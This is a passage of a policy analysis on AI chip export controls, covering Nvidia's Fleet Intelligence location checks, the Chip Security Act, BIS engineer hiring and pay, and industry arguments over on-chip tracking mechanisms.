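In December 2025 Nvidia announced an optional service that customers would install themselves to save power, find overheating machines and replace failing parts before they broke. The software could read data from the chips but not change how they worked. The announcement did not describe a location check, and in it Nvidia assured buyers that its chips had no tracking hardware, kill switches or back doors. According to Infobae, Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not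 say whether it could prevent smuggling.

Pinkston (2026) reports in *NVIDIA Launches Fleet Intelligence for GPU Monitoring* that the service became generally available on 11 May 2026. Nvidia developed it with feedback from cloud companies, including Lambda and IREN, and offered it for free. These customers wanted fewer breakdowns, and the engineers who met that demand also produced most of what an export-control officer would want, including an inventory of the chips and a daily check that nobody had altered their configuration.

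Then, on 30 November 2026, Nvidia made the tool compulsory for neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States. They will have to use Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, according to the company statement quoted in Mint's *Nvidia announces expanded national security, export control compliance programs*. Nvidia also said it would keep checking customers' sites after delivery. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips.

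Nvidia was under unusual pressure when it imposed the requirement, just under a year after presenting the software as optional. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned less than three weeks earlier, after reports about his relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore customer under criminal investigation in the US for allegedly smuggling chips to China. Megaspeed says it complies with export-control law. Huang returned after 11 days and was due to face questions from Congress in the week of the announcement.

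### How quickly a manufacturer can move

The short interval is good evidence that Nvidia can act fast when its managers want to. Its engineers had already done most of the work by that November, so Nvidia did not need to recruit a team of chip-security specialists. It had to decide which customers must install an existing program. This is what one would expect if the obstacle had been willingness rather than a shortage of engineers.

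But the case covers only one of the easier mechanisms. Fleet Intelligence relies on keys and attestation circuits that Nvidia had designed years earlier for customers who wanted to protect their data. A new counter or licence check would probably take the 18 months to four years that Ansari cites. Political pressure might persuade Nvidia to start sooner, but it would do much less to shorten manufacturing time.

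The requirement is also limited to neoclouds outside the US, which leaves out many other buyers. The 100,000 chips are a modest number for Nvidia, which says it runs hundreds of thousands in its own cloud service. Because attestation does not work on Hopper chips, the software cannot confirm the identity of an H200, the most advanced chip the US government has allowed Nvidia to sell to China.

Nvidia had not disclosed any enforcement procedures or penalties for customers who don't comply, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*. Since the software cannot alter the chip, a smuggler who removed the software would still have a working processor. Nvidia could refuse to sell that customer more chips, but this would not worry someone who had set up a shell company for a single purchase.

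Foster told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a stricter bill in 2027, under which an advanced chip would have to verify its licence before going online. Nvidia could not satisfy such a law with inspectors or an optional program. Its firmware engineers would have to build the check and defend it against the chip's owner. How quickly they did this would be a much better test of what pressure can achieve.

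### Directing the engineers through a defence contract

A government could also commission the work. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers what might happen if the US government took direct control of efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. Part of her imagined project would develop ways to verify compliance with international limits on AI, including features in the chips.

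She notes that the US Defense Production Act may allow the executive branch to make private companies accept contracts that national defence requires. She raises this to explain how the government could take over AI development without nationalising the companies. The same power, applied to chips, would let the government direct Nvidia's engineers through a defence contract, for instance to put a protected counter or a licence check into the next processor.

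The Chip Security Act specifies a result and lets companies look for the cheapest way to achieve it, which may be an inspector's visit. A contract has the advantage that it can name the feature, pay for it, and give government staff access to the design files. This would remove most of the obstacles outsiders face, provided the government had staff who could read the files.

Hastings-Woodhouse cautions that the feasibility of using the law so broadly is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. The contract would bind Nvidia, but its engineers could still resign, and the company could assign its best people to its next commercial chip and leave the government's work to the others. Foreign customers might also avoid a processor with features that the US military had ordered. Nvidia's assurances about tracking hardware and back doors suggest that it already worries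 about this.

### Why the government still needs its own engineers

Even if Nvidia's engineers build everything, someone else has to decide what they should build. Huizenga's text directs Commerce to require techniques that are feasible and appropriate when the law takes effect. If only the manufacturers can judge what is feasible, they will in effect write their own obligations. Foster could discuss the question with Nvidia's representatives because he had designed chips, but few officials or members of Congress have that experience.

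Writing the requirement also involves many technical choices. A rule on location has to specify how accurately and how often the chip must report its location, and how long it can go without reporting before someone investigates. If the rule is too strict, an ordinary power cut will look like smuggling. A company might comply with a rule that is too loose by letting customers enter the location themselves on a dashboard. An engineer who has built such a system would notice this loophole immediately, but a lawyer might not notice it until chips had gone missing.

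Someone then has to check the result, and at present a BIS auditor who receives a "pass" from Fleet Intelligence relies on the seller at every stage. Nvidia would risk a great deal by falsifying a result, so honest mistakes are probably the bigger danger. After Nvidia released the H100, Gu and colleagues found a weakness in its driver without the design files that Nvidia's engineers had.

The revised Act would require Commerce to consult experts in firmware and hardware security, including people at universities and federally funded research centres. Two years after enactment, and annually for the next three years, Commerce would have to assess how easily someone could tamper with the mechanisms and estimate what it would cost to defeat them on a large scale. A credible estimate requires people to attack real chips. Nvidia's staff could do this faster than anyone, but Nvidia would benefit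 from a high estimate.

The government would need far fewer engineers for this than Nvidia needs to design a processor. A dozen good ones might be enough to draft a rule, question the company's claims and commission attacks from university laboratories. At least some would have to be government employees, because an official has to decide whom to believe when Nvidia says something is impossible and a professor says it is easy. Under the June version of the Act, BIS and the rest of Commerce would have 210 days to choose which mechanisms to propose, and they would be competing with Nvidia to hire engineers.

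## The view that employers cannot match industry's terms

Any employer would find it hard to compete with Nvidia for engineers, and think tanks and government offices have less to offer than most. People who hold this view accept that enough engineers exist and that some would like to work on governance. They think the jobs pay too little, end too soon or require too much of applicants. If they are right, training more engineers would help little, but better contracts might help within months.

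### What the jobs pay

Advertised salaries are the easiest terms to compare, though few organisations in this field advertise for hardware engineers. TamperSec, a start-up that develops secure enclosures for AI hardware, advertised for an electronic engineer to design its tamper sensors and an embedded systems engineer to write their firmware. RAND advertised for an *AI Security Resident* at three levels of seniority, open to people who have worked in security, software, firmware or hardware engineering. OpenAI advertised for a *Hardware Platform Security Architect* to take charge of the security of its hardware, including chips it is helping to design. TamperSec's advertisement gives a closing date of 16 March but no year, and the other two are undated, so the comparison is only approximate.

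| Post | Place | Advertised pay per year | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| TamperSec, electronic engineer | London | £45,000–65,000 | Stock options, in person |
| TamperSec, electronic engineer | San Francisco | $120,000–150,000 | Stock options, in person |
| TamperSec, embedded systems engineer | London | £50,000–70,000 | Stock options, in person |
| TamperSec, embedded systems engineer | San Francisco | $130,000–160,000 | Stock options, in person |
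| RAND, associate | Five US cities, or possibly remote | $118,500–171,900 | Two years, renewable |
| RAND, specialist | Five US cities, or possibly remote | $146,200–211,900 | Two years, renewable |
| RAND, expert | Five US cities, or possibly remote | $167,300–261,400 | Two years, renewable |
| OpenAI, hardware platform security architect | Remote within the US | $293,000–490,000 | Equity |

The bottom of OpenAI's pay range is nearly twice the top of TamperSec's, but much of that gap comes from seniority. OpenAI wants at least ten years' experience in hardware security or a closely related field, while TamperSec asks for a degree and some solid experience and treats knowledge of secure hardware as a bonus. RAND's expert level is a fairer comparison. Its maximum is about $32,000 below OpenAI's minimum for an architect, and OpenAI's maximum is almost twice RAND's, before equity. RAND's figures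 include the extra pay its staff receive when they take holiday, so its base salaries are a little lower.

However, OpenAI probably pays more than most chip makers, where most of these engineers work, so someone who left an ordinary job at a chip company for RAND might give up much less than the table suggests. But chip makers also tend to pay partly in shares, and Nvidia's have risen so much in recent years that a long-serving engineer there could lose far more by leaving than the salary alone suggests.

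Pay also varies greatly with location. TamperSec's London offer to an electronic engineer is between $58,500 and $84,500 (at $1.30 to the pound), roughly half what it would pay the same person in San Francisco. In London, the company offered more for a role finding customers than for either engineering role, but in San Francisco it offered less, which suggests that American technology companies have driven up engineers' pay in particular. A funder with a fixed budget could therefore hire more engineers in London, provided enough of the right people live there or would move. TamperSec can generally sponsor a British visa, but offers help with an American one only to exceptional candidates.

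### Short contracts and no laboratory

An experienced engineer might accept the lower salary but still turn the job down because the contract is short. RAND's residents get two-year contracts that may be renewed, and small non-profits often depend on grants of a year or two and cannot promise more. Such a contract might end before a chip maker could finish a single governance feature. Jobs at chip companies are usually permanent, and employees typically receive their shares over several years, so those who leave early give up the shares they have not yet received.

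The work also differs. RAND's residents write policy briefs at short notice and longer research reports. They may also build software, such as tools for evaluating what AI systems can do in a cyberattack, and applicants can submit a code sample instead of a writing sample. But the job doesn't require them to design or attack a chip. OpenAI's architect would work with the company's chip designers on secure boot, enclaves and key protection, which is much closer to the engineering that hardware governance needs. An engineer who cares about hardware governance could reasonably decide that the OpenAI job, which also pays better, would do more for it.

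A think tank would also struggle to provide the equipment. Some physical attacks, such as measuring a chip's power use or briefly disturbing its supply voltage, need only cheap bench equipment. But attacks on the silicon itself can require electron microscopes and ion beams, and design work requires expensive software and confidential data from the factory that will make the chip. Universities have some of this and may rent out time on it, but an engineer used to an in-house laboratory will find that slow.

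Engineers may also worry about returning to industry later. Nvidia has gone from Hopper to Blackwell to Vera Rubin in a few years, so someone who spends two years writing briefs could miss a whole generation of hardware. Engineers who have publicly criticised a manufacturer's security may wonder whether it will hire them again. But chip companies often complain that they cannot find enough experienced people, and they need staff who understand export rules, so returning may be easier than it looks from inside a company.

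TamperSec avoids most of these problems. Its engineers build and test hardware, and they keep skills that any electronics company would want. But they have to work in the office, and the last hiring stage before reference checks is a paid trial with the founder, possibly in person. Someone with a full-time job at a chip company would probably have to take leave for the trial.

Nobody seems to have surveyed engineers who turned down such jobs, so how much each of these deterrents matters is guesswork. The evidence on pay is better, but a low advertised salary does not show that the post stayed empty, and neither TamperSec nor RAND has said that it lost a hardware engineer to a better offer.

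### What it would cost to pay more

Ten engineers at the middle of OpenAI's range would cost about $3.9 million a year in salaries, which is not a large sum for a major foundation. A well-funded non-profit could pay for a few very good engineers, so "cannot match" is too strong, at least on salary. Equity is harder to match because a non-profit has no shares to give.

The main difficulty is probably inside the organisation. RAND lists "internal equity", or fairness between colleagues, among the factors it considers when making an offer. A think tank that paid a chip architect $390,000 would have to justify the salary to a senior researcher earning half as much, and perhaps to donors who compare overheads. The funder might find it simpler to pay a start-up or a university laboratory, where high pay for engineers looks normal and the equipment is already there. That would get things built,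 but the think tank would still have nobody who could tell officials whether a proposal was sound.

Some people will also take a large pay cut for work they believe in. Organisations that try to reduce catastrophic risks from AI rely heavily on this, but it mostly helps them hire people who already share their concerns. A packaging engineer who has never heard of compute governance doesn't have that reason to accept half the salary.

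### Who can take a job at BIS

A government office cannot decide to double a salary, because law and regulation set its pay. BIS is the most important case because it would have to judge chip features under the Chip Security Act. Matthew Borman, who now practises trade law at a private firm, worked there for more than two decades and was among the most senior people in its licensing and rulemaking arm when he left in early 2025. In a discussion later that year, he acknowledged that BIS struggles to hire and keep employees, partly because they can earn more in industry. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Former Official*, he said that the agency attracts recruits with its mission and the chance to meet leaders in business and government. "You get a lot more responsibility a lot sooner," he said, but he described keeping those recruits as the challenge.

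His remarks are the closest thing to a documented statement that pay makes recruitment hard. But he was talking about BIS employees in general, and he did not say that any work on chip features was delayed because an engineer took a job in industry instead.

Pay is only one of the barriers. In an undated advertisement, the US Department of Commerce offers a general engineer post at BIS at GS-15, the top grade of the ordinary federal pay scale. The engineer would help to write regulations, evaluate proposed exports, process licence applications and deal with technical disputes. Applicants must be US citizens, and the person hired must obtain a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence before starting work.

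The citizenship rule at BIS excludes many people at American chip companies and universities, whatever the salary. RAND prefers but does not require candidates who can get a clearance, and will consider supporting a visa. BIS has good reasons to be stricter, since its staff handle intelligence about smugglers and the commercial secrets of exporters. But a clearance investigation can take many months, while an engineer with an offer from a chip company can often start within weeks.

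The experience requirement may exclude even more people. Applicants need a year of senior work in which they assessed technology for export-control or regulatory decisions and used licence applications or product classifications to judge risks to national security. An engineer who had spent fifteen years designing roots of trust at Nvidia but had never worked on an export licence would apparently not qualify, while a member of Nvidia's compliance staff with an engineering degree might. The requirement makes sense for a job that consists largely of licensing, but it would be a poor way to find someone who could tell whether a smuggler could fool a location check.

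The successful applicant also has to file a confidential financial disclosure report. Federal conflict-of-interest rules generally bar officials from decisions that affect companies in which they own a significant stake, so an engineer with savings in Nvidia shares would probably have to sell them or stay out of decisions about Nvidia. Staying out would exclude the engineer from much of the most interesting work at BIS.

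Slow federal hiring is less of a problem for this post. Commerce advertised it under direct-hire authority, which lets an agency skip the usual rating and ranking of candidates and the preference for veterans. Applicants still had to take an online assessment and reach a minimum score in competencies such as stress tolerance. Commerce told them to allow at least three hours for the assessment. The security clearance probably takes far longer than the rest of the hiring process.

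### The losses of 2025

BIS also lost existing staff. Export Compliance Daily reported in 2025 that dozens of career officials had left US enforcement agencies since President Trump returned to office, including senior engineers, division directors and leading experts on the export regulations. In April 2026, Bloomberg tried to count the departures from BIS in a report that Transport Topics also published as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*.

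Three reported staff losses of about 20% refer to different bodies. Bloomberg's "nearly 20%" is for Export Administration, the unit of BIS that writes rules and handles licences. A March 2024 budget document listed 218 employees there, and nearly a fifth of them had since left, according to LinkedIn profiles, the agency's website and interviews. BIS as a whole had shrunk by 101 employees, or 19%, since 2024, according to government personnel data. The third figure is for the entire Commerce Department, which also includes the weather service and the Census Bureau. In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren cited Congress's auditors in writing that Commerce had lost roughly 20% of its staff. She linked this to delays at BIS but also asked how many employees BIS itself had lost, so she evidently did not have an official figure.

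None of these figures is a count of engineers. Bloomberg's sources said the dozens of people who had left included several senior advisers and engineers, and some said at least 15 licensing officers had left. Some licensing officers may be engineers by training, since the GS-15 job combines licensing and engineering work. Nobody has published how many engineers BIS had before 2025 or has now, let alone how many understood chip security. The director responsible for semiconductor licences also left, which may have affected chip policy more than the loss of several junior staff.

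Critics blame the agency's leaders. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, told Bloomberg that much of the trouble came from their "baseless distrust and marginalization of career staff". Several of Bloomberg's sources said that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, insisted on reviewing and being able to veto nearly every licence, which his predecessors had rarely done. Others described abrupt policy changes. For example, career staff reportedly warned Kessler that a rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies would be hard to implement. He went ahead, and the administration soon suspended the rule as part of a trade truce with China.

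A person familiar with the bureau's operations, however, told Bloomberg that many of those who left were disgruntled employees who did not want to change how they worked after Trump took office. The person also called the story about the subsidiaries rule a misrepresentation, and blamed the drop in processed licences partly on a 43-day government shutdown and a 15% fall in applications. BIS aimed to add 100 staff by July 2026. A White House spokesman said the agency no longer approved sensitive exports without proper scrutiny. Nazak Nikakhtar, who had performed the under secretary's duties in Trump's first term, praised Kessler's commitment to national security.

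Both accounts concern relations between leaders and staff and have little to do with salaries. Industry also paid better than BIS in 2023 and 2024, when there was no comparable exodus, so pay alone cannot explain why so many people left in 2025. The Commerce Department as a whole shrank by about the same proportion as BIS, even though chip companies do not compete for most of its weather forecasters or census statisticians. Government-wide pressure to cut staff probably explains a large part of both losses, and Kessler's management may explain some of the rest. The boom in AI chips presumably gave engineers who wanted to leave somewhere to go, and it will make them expensive to replace.

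BIS was short of expertise even before it lost 101 people. When BIS was requesting its 2025 budget, the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, cited a congressional finding that the bureau had at one point employed only one person who could operate the system for publishing federal rules. It had just gone from one Mandarin speaker to two. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that BIS's funded positions rose from 403 in 2013 to 585 in 2024. If the 101 people lost were 19% of the staff, BIS had about 530 employees before they left. GAO's count and this estimate may not measure staffing in the same way, but they suggest that dozens of funded positions were already empty.

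### What Congress has paid for

In March 2025, while staff were leaving, the administration cut $20 million from the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) funds for that year. Two months later, the *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) requested a very large increase, to $303 million for fiscal year 2026. The request included $6 million and 19 positions for "specialized engineers", and another $106 million and 226 positions for enforcement agents and export control officers abroad.

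The House bill backed the full increase (Export Compliance Daily, *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS*, 2025), but the Senate committee approved only $211 million (Export Compliance Daily, *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version*, 2025). Congress eventually gave BIS $235 million, 23% more than in 2025 (Mondaq, *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*). Bloomberg reported, however, that most of the new money was for enforcement jobs, not Export Administration, where the engineers work. It is unclear whether Congress paid for any of the 19.

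For fiscal year 2027, BIS asked for twice as many positions. Kessler (2026) requested $11.7 million and 38 positions "to add specialized engineers and technical experts" in *FY27 BIS Budget*, a statement to the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July. These staff would assess technology and make the licensing determinations that enforcement cases rely on. They would also testify as technical witnesses in criminal cases, according to *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

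The request therefore shows that BIS wants more engineers, but not that it wants them for hardware governance. Telling a court whether a seized processor needed an export licence is a different job from finding out whether someone can extract the processor's keys, and Kessler mentioned neither key extraction nor location verification. He complained that the agency had too few positions, above all in its enforcement unit, which he wanted to expand from 299 to 669. He did not say that BIS had trouble filling engineering posts.

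Enforcement agents are also easier to justify to Congress than engineers. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told a House subcommittee in April that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). BIS's penalties give his claim some support, since they totaled $324 million in 2025, more than the agency's 2026 budget. An engineer who finds a weakness in a chip's location check may prevent a lot of smuggling without bringing in a fine.

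Congress has not yet granted the 38 positions. The House Appropriations Committee approved its spending bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May 2026, according to its announcement, *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). The bill contains the full $450 million that BIS requested. In the Senate, a draft bill from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) is dated 12 November, and the summary in Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* lists $414.2 million for BIS. Both chambers have passed a stopgap that holds spending at 2026 levels until 11 December, according to Harvard's *Congress Extends Government Funding Through December 11* (2026). The two committees' figures are close enough that BIS will probably get a large increase if Congress passes a full budget. It is unclear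 how much of that increase would pay for engineers, since the 38 posts account for under 3% of the request.

Even with money for more posts, BIS would still have to work out which engineers to hire. GAO found that the agency had no long-term workforce plan and worked out its staffing needs one year at a time as part of its budget request. Its last bureau-wide planning exercise was in 2016, according to GAO, six years before the first controls on AI chips. BIS may well need someone who can attack a secure enclave, but it has had no systematic process to identify that need.

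### A bill to hire 25 experts

Some members of Congress also want to loosen the hiring rules. The U.S. House of Representatives' *BIS STRENGTH Act* (2026), which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in January, would let BIS appoint up to 25 experts from outside the civil service. They could earn as much as the most senior federal specialists and serve for up to five years, with a possible one-year extension. BIS could also study each year which gaps in its expertise had been "difficult to fill through the civil service" and were holding back its work.

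This wording does not prove that such gaps exist for chip engineers. But the bill would allow BIS to look for them and require it to report its findings to Congress, which could supply the missing evidence. A report that BIS had advertised three times for a hardware-security engineer without success would be much more informative than general complaints about federal pay.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 7003, BIS Strategic Talent Recruitment to Enhance National Guardrails* (2026) estimates that each expert would cost an average of $390,000 a year in salary, benefits and operating expenses. The 25 experts together would cost around $10 million a year, about 2% of BIS's requested budget. Kessler's 38 engineers would cost about $308,000 each, probably counting similar expenses. The government can afford to pay a small group of engineers considerably more than it does now, and mainly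 needs permission to do so.

Even then it could not match OpenAI, because the bill caps extra payments to keep an expert's total compensation below the Vice President's. That is far below the top of OpenAI's range, and the job comes without equity. The cap might not matter much to a professor or a mid-career engineer at an ordinary chip company, but it would matter to the senior architects whom Nvidia and OpenAI most want to keep. A five-year post, or a shorter scheme that brings in outside experts for a year or two, could still suit someone who sees government service as a temporary break from industry.

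The bill would leave other barriers in place. It would free BIS from competitive hiring procedures, but it explicitly does not waive requirements on background checks or qualifications. If BIS copied the experience requirement from its GS-15 advertisement, it could have to reject an Nvidia engineer even though it could offer a better salary. It would do better to write new requirements based on the work it needs done, such as testing firmware, reviewing cryptographic protocols and estimating the cost of a physical attack. A new hiring authority would also not help much if experienced staff kept leaving because they felt that nobody listened to them, since a reputation for ignoring advice would probably deter engineers from leaving good jobs to join.

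The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in April 2026, and two senators introduced the *BIS STRENGTH Act* (2026) in August. The CBO had assumed that recruitment would begin before October 2026 and that BIS would have all 25 experts by the end of September 2027. Because the Senate started so late, both dates would probably be later. Most of these experts would probably still be waiting for background checks in the summer of 2027, when Commerce's first report under the Chip Security Act could be due.

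## The view that the mechanisms are unready or unwanted

The chip industry and several policy writers argue, roughly, that the proposed features do not belong in chips at all, so hiring experts at BIS to assess them would achieve little. Their best argument begins with the fact that a data-centre chip stays in service for years, along with any flaw in its circuits. If Congress orders manufacturers to add features that nobody has tested extensively against attack, a huge number of machines will share the same weaknesses. Smugglers, who have physical access to the chips, will find ways around the features, and honest customers will bear most of the burden. Some of those customers will buy from Huawei instead, and the United States will lose the market position that makes its export controls work. If all this is right, hiring more engineers would only speed up the addition of features that should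 not be added.

The argument combines three claims: the mechanisms cannot be built, they can be built but not secured, and nobody should build them even if they are secure. Engineers can find out whether a mechanism works and estimate what it would cost to defeat, but they have no special authority on how much smuggling is tolerable under an export control, or on whether one government should have power over computers in another country.

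### What the chip industry calls infeasible

John Neuffer, who runs the Semiconductor Industry Association, the main trade association for American chip companies, opposed the Chip Security Act on 3 March 2026. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), he rejected blanket mandates for on-chip mechanisms that were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Only infeasibility would make recruiting engineers pointless, since new mechanisms need time and engineers can test the untested ones. The statement is two paragraphs long and gives no technical reasons.

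The association had given its reasons in July 2025, when it and six other trade groups wrote to the leaders of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. They objected that nobody had tried location checks at the scale they said was needed, tens of millions of chips and AI servers, or against owners who wanted to defeat them. They wrote that demonstrations under controlled conditions did not show what would happen in real data centres. Many data centres are air-gapped, with intermittent internet access or none, so their chips could not reliably answer a distant server. The groups also worried that rushed features would make chips slower or less reliable.

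The revised bill partly addresses this, because inspectors can count the chips in an air-gapped building. It also requires only feasible techniques, so it can hardly demand the impossible, though it may allow weak ones. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the blogger Rehman (2026) objects that the inspections are "periodic" when they should be random, though she says she has no legal experience. An owner who knew the inspection date could borrow chips to fill the racks.

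Nvidia has also made it hard to maintain that the mechanisms are infeasible. Eastland contrasts the industry's earlier doubts with Nvidia's decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds, and Nvidia's representatives had reportedly told Foster in private that the company could comply with the Act. But the software covers 100,000 chips, less than 1% of the total the trade groups had in mind. If one compliant chip in a thousand failed a monthly check, 20 million chips would produce 20,000 false alarms a month. Most of those chips would probably pass a second check, but BIS has only a few hundred employees to investigate the rest. A trial on a few hundred thousand chips in ordinary data centres would show how common such failures are.

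Before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, Jensen Huang blamed the supply chain for the difficulty of tracking chips. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he said that chips had reached China through "our customers' customers' customer". Such resale chains are a good reason to doubt sales records, but they also support the case for checking the chip directly, since it can identify itself however many companies have resold it.

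A chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it. Hoefer (2025) points out in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that a processor in Singapore might run cloud services for an American company or belong to an intermediary with ties to China. Location checks address smuggling but do nothing about Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. The Commerce Department issued a separate rule on remote access in November 2026.

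### Checks that the owner can defeat

Hoefer also argues that location beacons, GPS components and features that "call home" would expose chips to direct attacks and to spoofing, in which someone feeds the system a false location. An owner could send simple location signals through a proxy network or switch them off. The system might also reveal where sensitive computers are. Law-abiding companies would have to install unproven equipment, interpret unclear rules and report false alarms, while smugglers kept using resellers and complicated financing. Hoefer calls this "regulatory theater" and prefers better vetting of customers, closer oversight of resellers and more monitoring of cloud services.

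He is right about systems that infer a location from an internet address, but timed signals are harder to fool. As CNAS explains, the time a chip takes to reply sets a maximum distance between it and the server, because no signal travels faster than light. A proxy delays the reply, so it can make the chip look farther away but never nearer. The method can show that a chip is outside China without revealing its exact location or what it is computing. How well it works over real networks has to be determined by measurement.

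Timing does not help once a smuggler has extracted the chip's key. CNAS, which supports the mechanisms, concedes that existing versions must be "significantly hardened" against well-funded attackers. It also warns that rushed versions might force a choice between security and usability. Critics and defenders therefore agree on much of the engineering but disagree about whether to start with imperfect mechanisms.

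Nvidia's main worry is that the features would create new weaknesses. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a blog post by its chief security officer, David Reber, argues that good security comes in layers, so that no single flaw can bring down a system. Reber says a remote shut-off switch would create such a flaw, because anyone who gained control of it could disable every chip that has one. He lists CT scanners and air-traffic radar among the equipment that uses Nvidia's processors, and compares the switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake of a car it has sold. He contrasts the switch with Spectre and Meltdown, two vulnerabilities that researchers found in ordinary processors. Governments and companies worked together to fix those, but manufacturers would have to leave a mandatory switch in place.

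This is a strong argument against a shut-off switch but a much weaker one against a location check. A hijacked switch may stop a data centre from working, whereas a defeated location check gives officials a false answer and leaves the export control about as weak as it was before. Reber himself accepts optional monitoring software that customers install knowingly, which is how Nvidia first offered Fleet Intelligence.

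The Chip Security Act makes a similar distinction. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, a draft excluded consumer hardware and prohibited features that would weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process. But that prohibition would not by itself make a mechanism secure, and someone would still have to attack the mechanism to find out how secure it was. A false "pass" could do serious harm if the government had loosened its export rules because it trusted the check.

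### Deterrence without unbreakable hardware

CNAS expects good mechanisms to "detect and deter" smuggling, which doesn't require every chip to resist every attack.

If a smuggler tampers with 2,400 chips, the number in the Malaysian case, and each has a one in a thousand chance of revealing the tampering, the chance that at least one will do so is about 91%. A single suspicious chip could lead investigators to the reseller, who has more to lose than a shell company, and from there to the rest of the shipment. The same reasoning might apply to a government that secretly broke an agreement to limit AI development. If exposed, it could lose access to foreign chips, and its rivals could stop limiting their own development, so even a modest risk of exposure might deter it.

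But the calculation holds only if each chip carries a separate risk of being caught. A smuggler who found a firmware flaw that worked on every chip could move 2,400 almost as safely as one. Engineers therefore most need to learn how much an attack costs to repeat. An attack that takes a week per chip in a laboratory with an ion beam would make bulk smuggling very expensive, whereas one that anyone can download as a program would make the mechanism nearly worthless. Deterrence also requires someone to follow up suspicious results, and BIS may not have the staff. Elected officials have to decide how much smuggling is acceptable, although engineers can estimate the risk to the smuggler.

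This argument does little to support a shut-off switch, because the switch has to resist criminals and hostile governments who want to cause damage and might need only one successful attack to do it.

### Surveillance, state power and foreign customers

Some critics would object even to a mechanism that worked perfectly. Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify where their chips are. In DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, he objects to a government mandate, and above all to the bill's mention of "workload verification methods". These might report what a chip is computing, which would reveal far more than the country it is in. A foreign ministry or a drug company could reasonably refuse to buy a processor that sent information about the buyer's work to Washington.

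Defenders reply that an enclave could confirm a single fact, such as whether a training run stayed below a limit, without exposing the data or the code. This is possible in principle, but existing enclaves cover far too few chips for the largest training runs. Flynn's argument also applies whatever the mechanism does. He calls allies' existing fears about American technology unfounded but still expects them to reduce sales, because Chinese companies would advertise their own chips as tracking-free.

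Such suspicions have already arisen in China without a mandate. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor "Kill Switch" in AI Chips* reports that China's internet regulator demanded documents from Nvidia about an alleged back door in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that there was one. The Chinese government wants its companies to buy domestic chips, so its complaint is weak evidence of how customers in Germany or India would react. But a law requiring tracking would make Nvidia's denials harder to believe.

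In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to place commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and selling them as "ITAR-free", after the regulations they avoided. He fears the same will happen with AI chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. Those sales are weak evidence about the effect of tracking, because American export controls and Chinese policy had already kept many of Nvidia's chips out of that market. The satellite case is more relevant, although those rules restricted sales, while a location check mostly operates after the sale.

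CNAS draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same danger. It argues that today's blanket controls already encourage foreign companies to remove American parts from their products, and that better information would allow narrower controls. Six companies made a similar case to congressional leaders in June 2026, expecting verification to bring faster export approvals and more sales, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. Both predictions depend on governments relaxing the old rules once they have the new checks.

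A more serious concern is that a government able to disable chips abroad might threaten to do so in a trade dispute with an ally, or against a company it disliked. The current bill would only locate chips, but Foster's planned licensing bill would go further, so it is reasonable to fear that tracking will lead to control. Engineers can make abuse harder by limiting what a chip reports, publishing the code, or requiring several independent bodies to approve a shutdown. But foreign buyers know that a later Congress could remove those protections.

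### Who has something to gain

Nvidia has reason to oppose new requirements, since they would add costs and it is paid for a chip even if a customer later smuggles it. In September 2026 Nvidia and its rival AMD were seeking changes to the Act, according to a Politico report relayed in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. In December, two months after Nvidia had dismissed the known diversion of chips as insignificant, Huang told senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I need to be more careful'* (2026). He did not say how many, so both statements could be true, but the second makes it harder to argue that there is no problem to solve.

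Supporters have interests too. FDD Action's *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026) endorses the bill as a way to keep advanced chips from the Chinese Communist Party, and politicians in both parties gain from looking tough on China. The six companies told Congress they expected commercial benefits. Start-ups that sell location software or secure enclosures would gain customers from a mandate, and researchers who work on the mechanisms would probably get grants more easily.

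### Testing before or after the law

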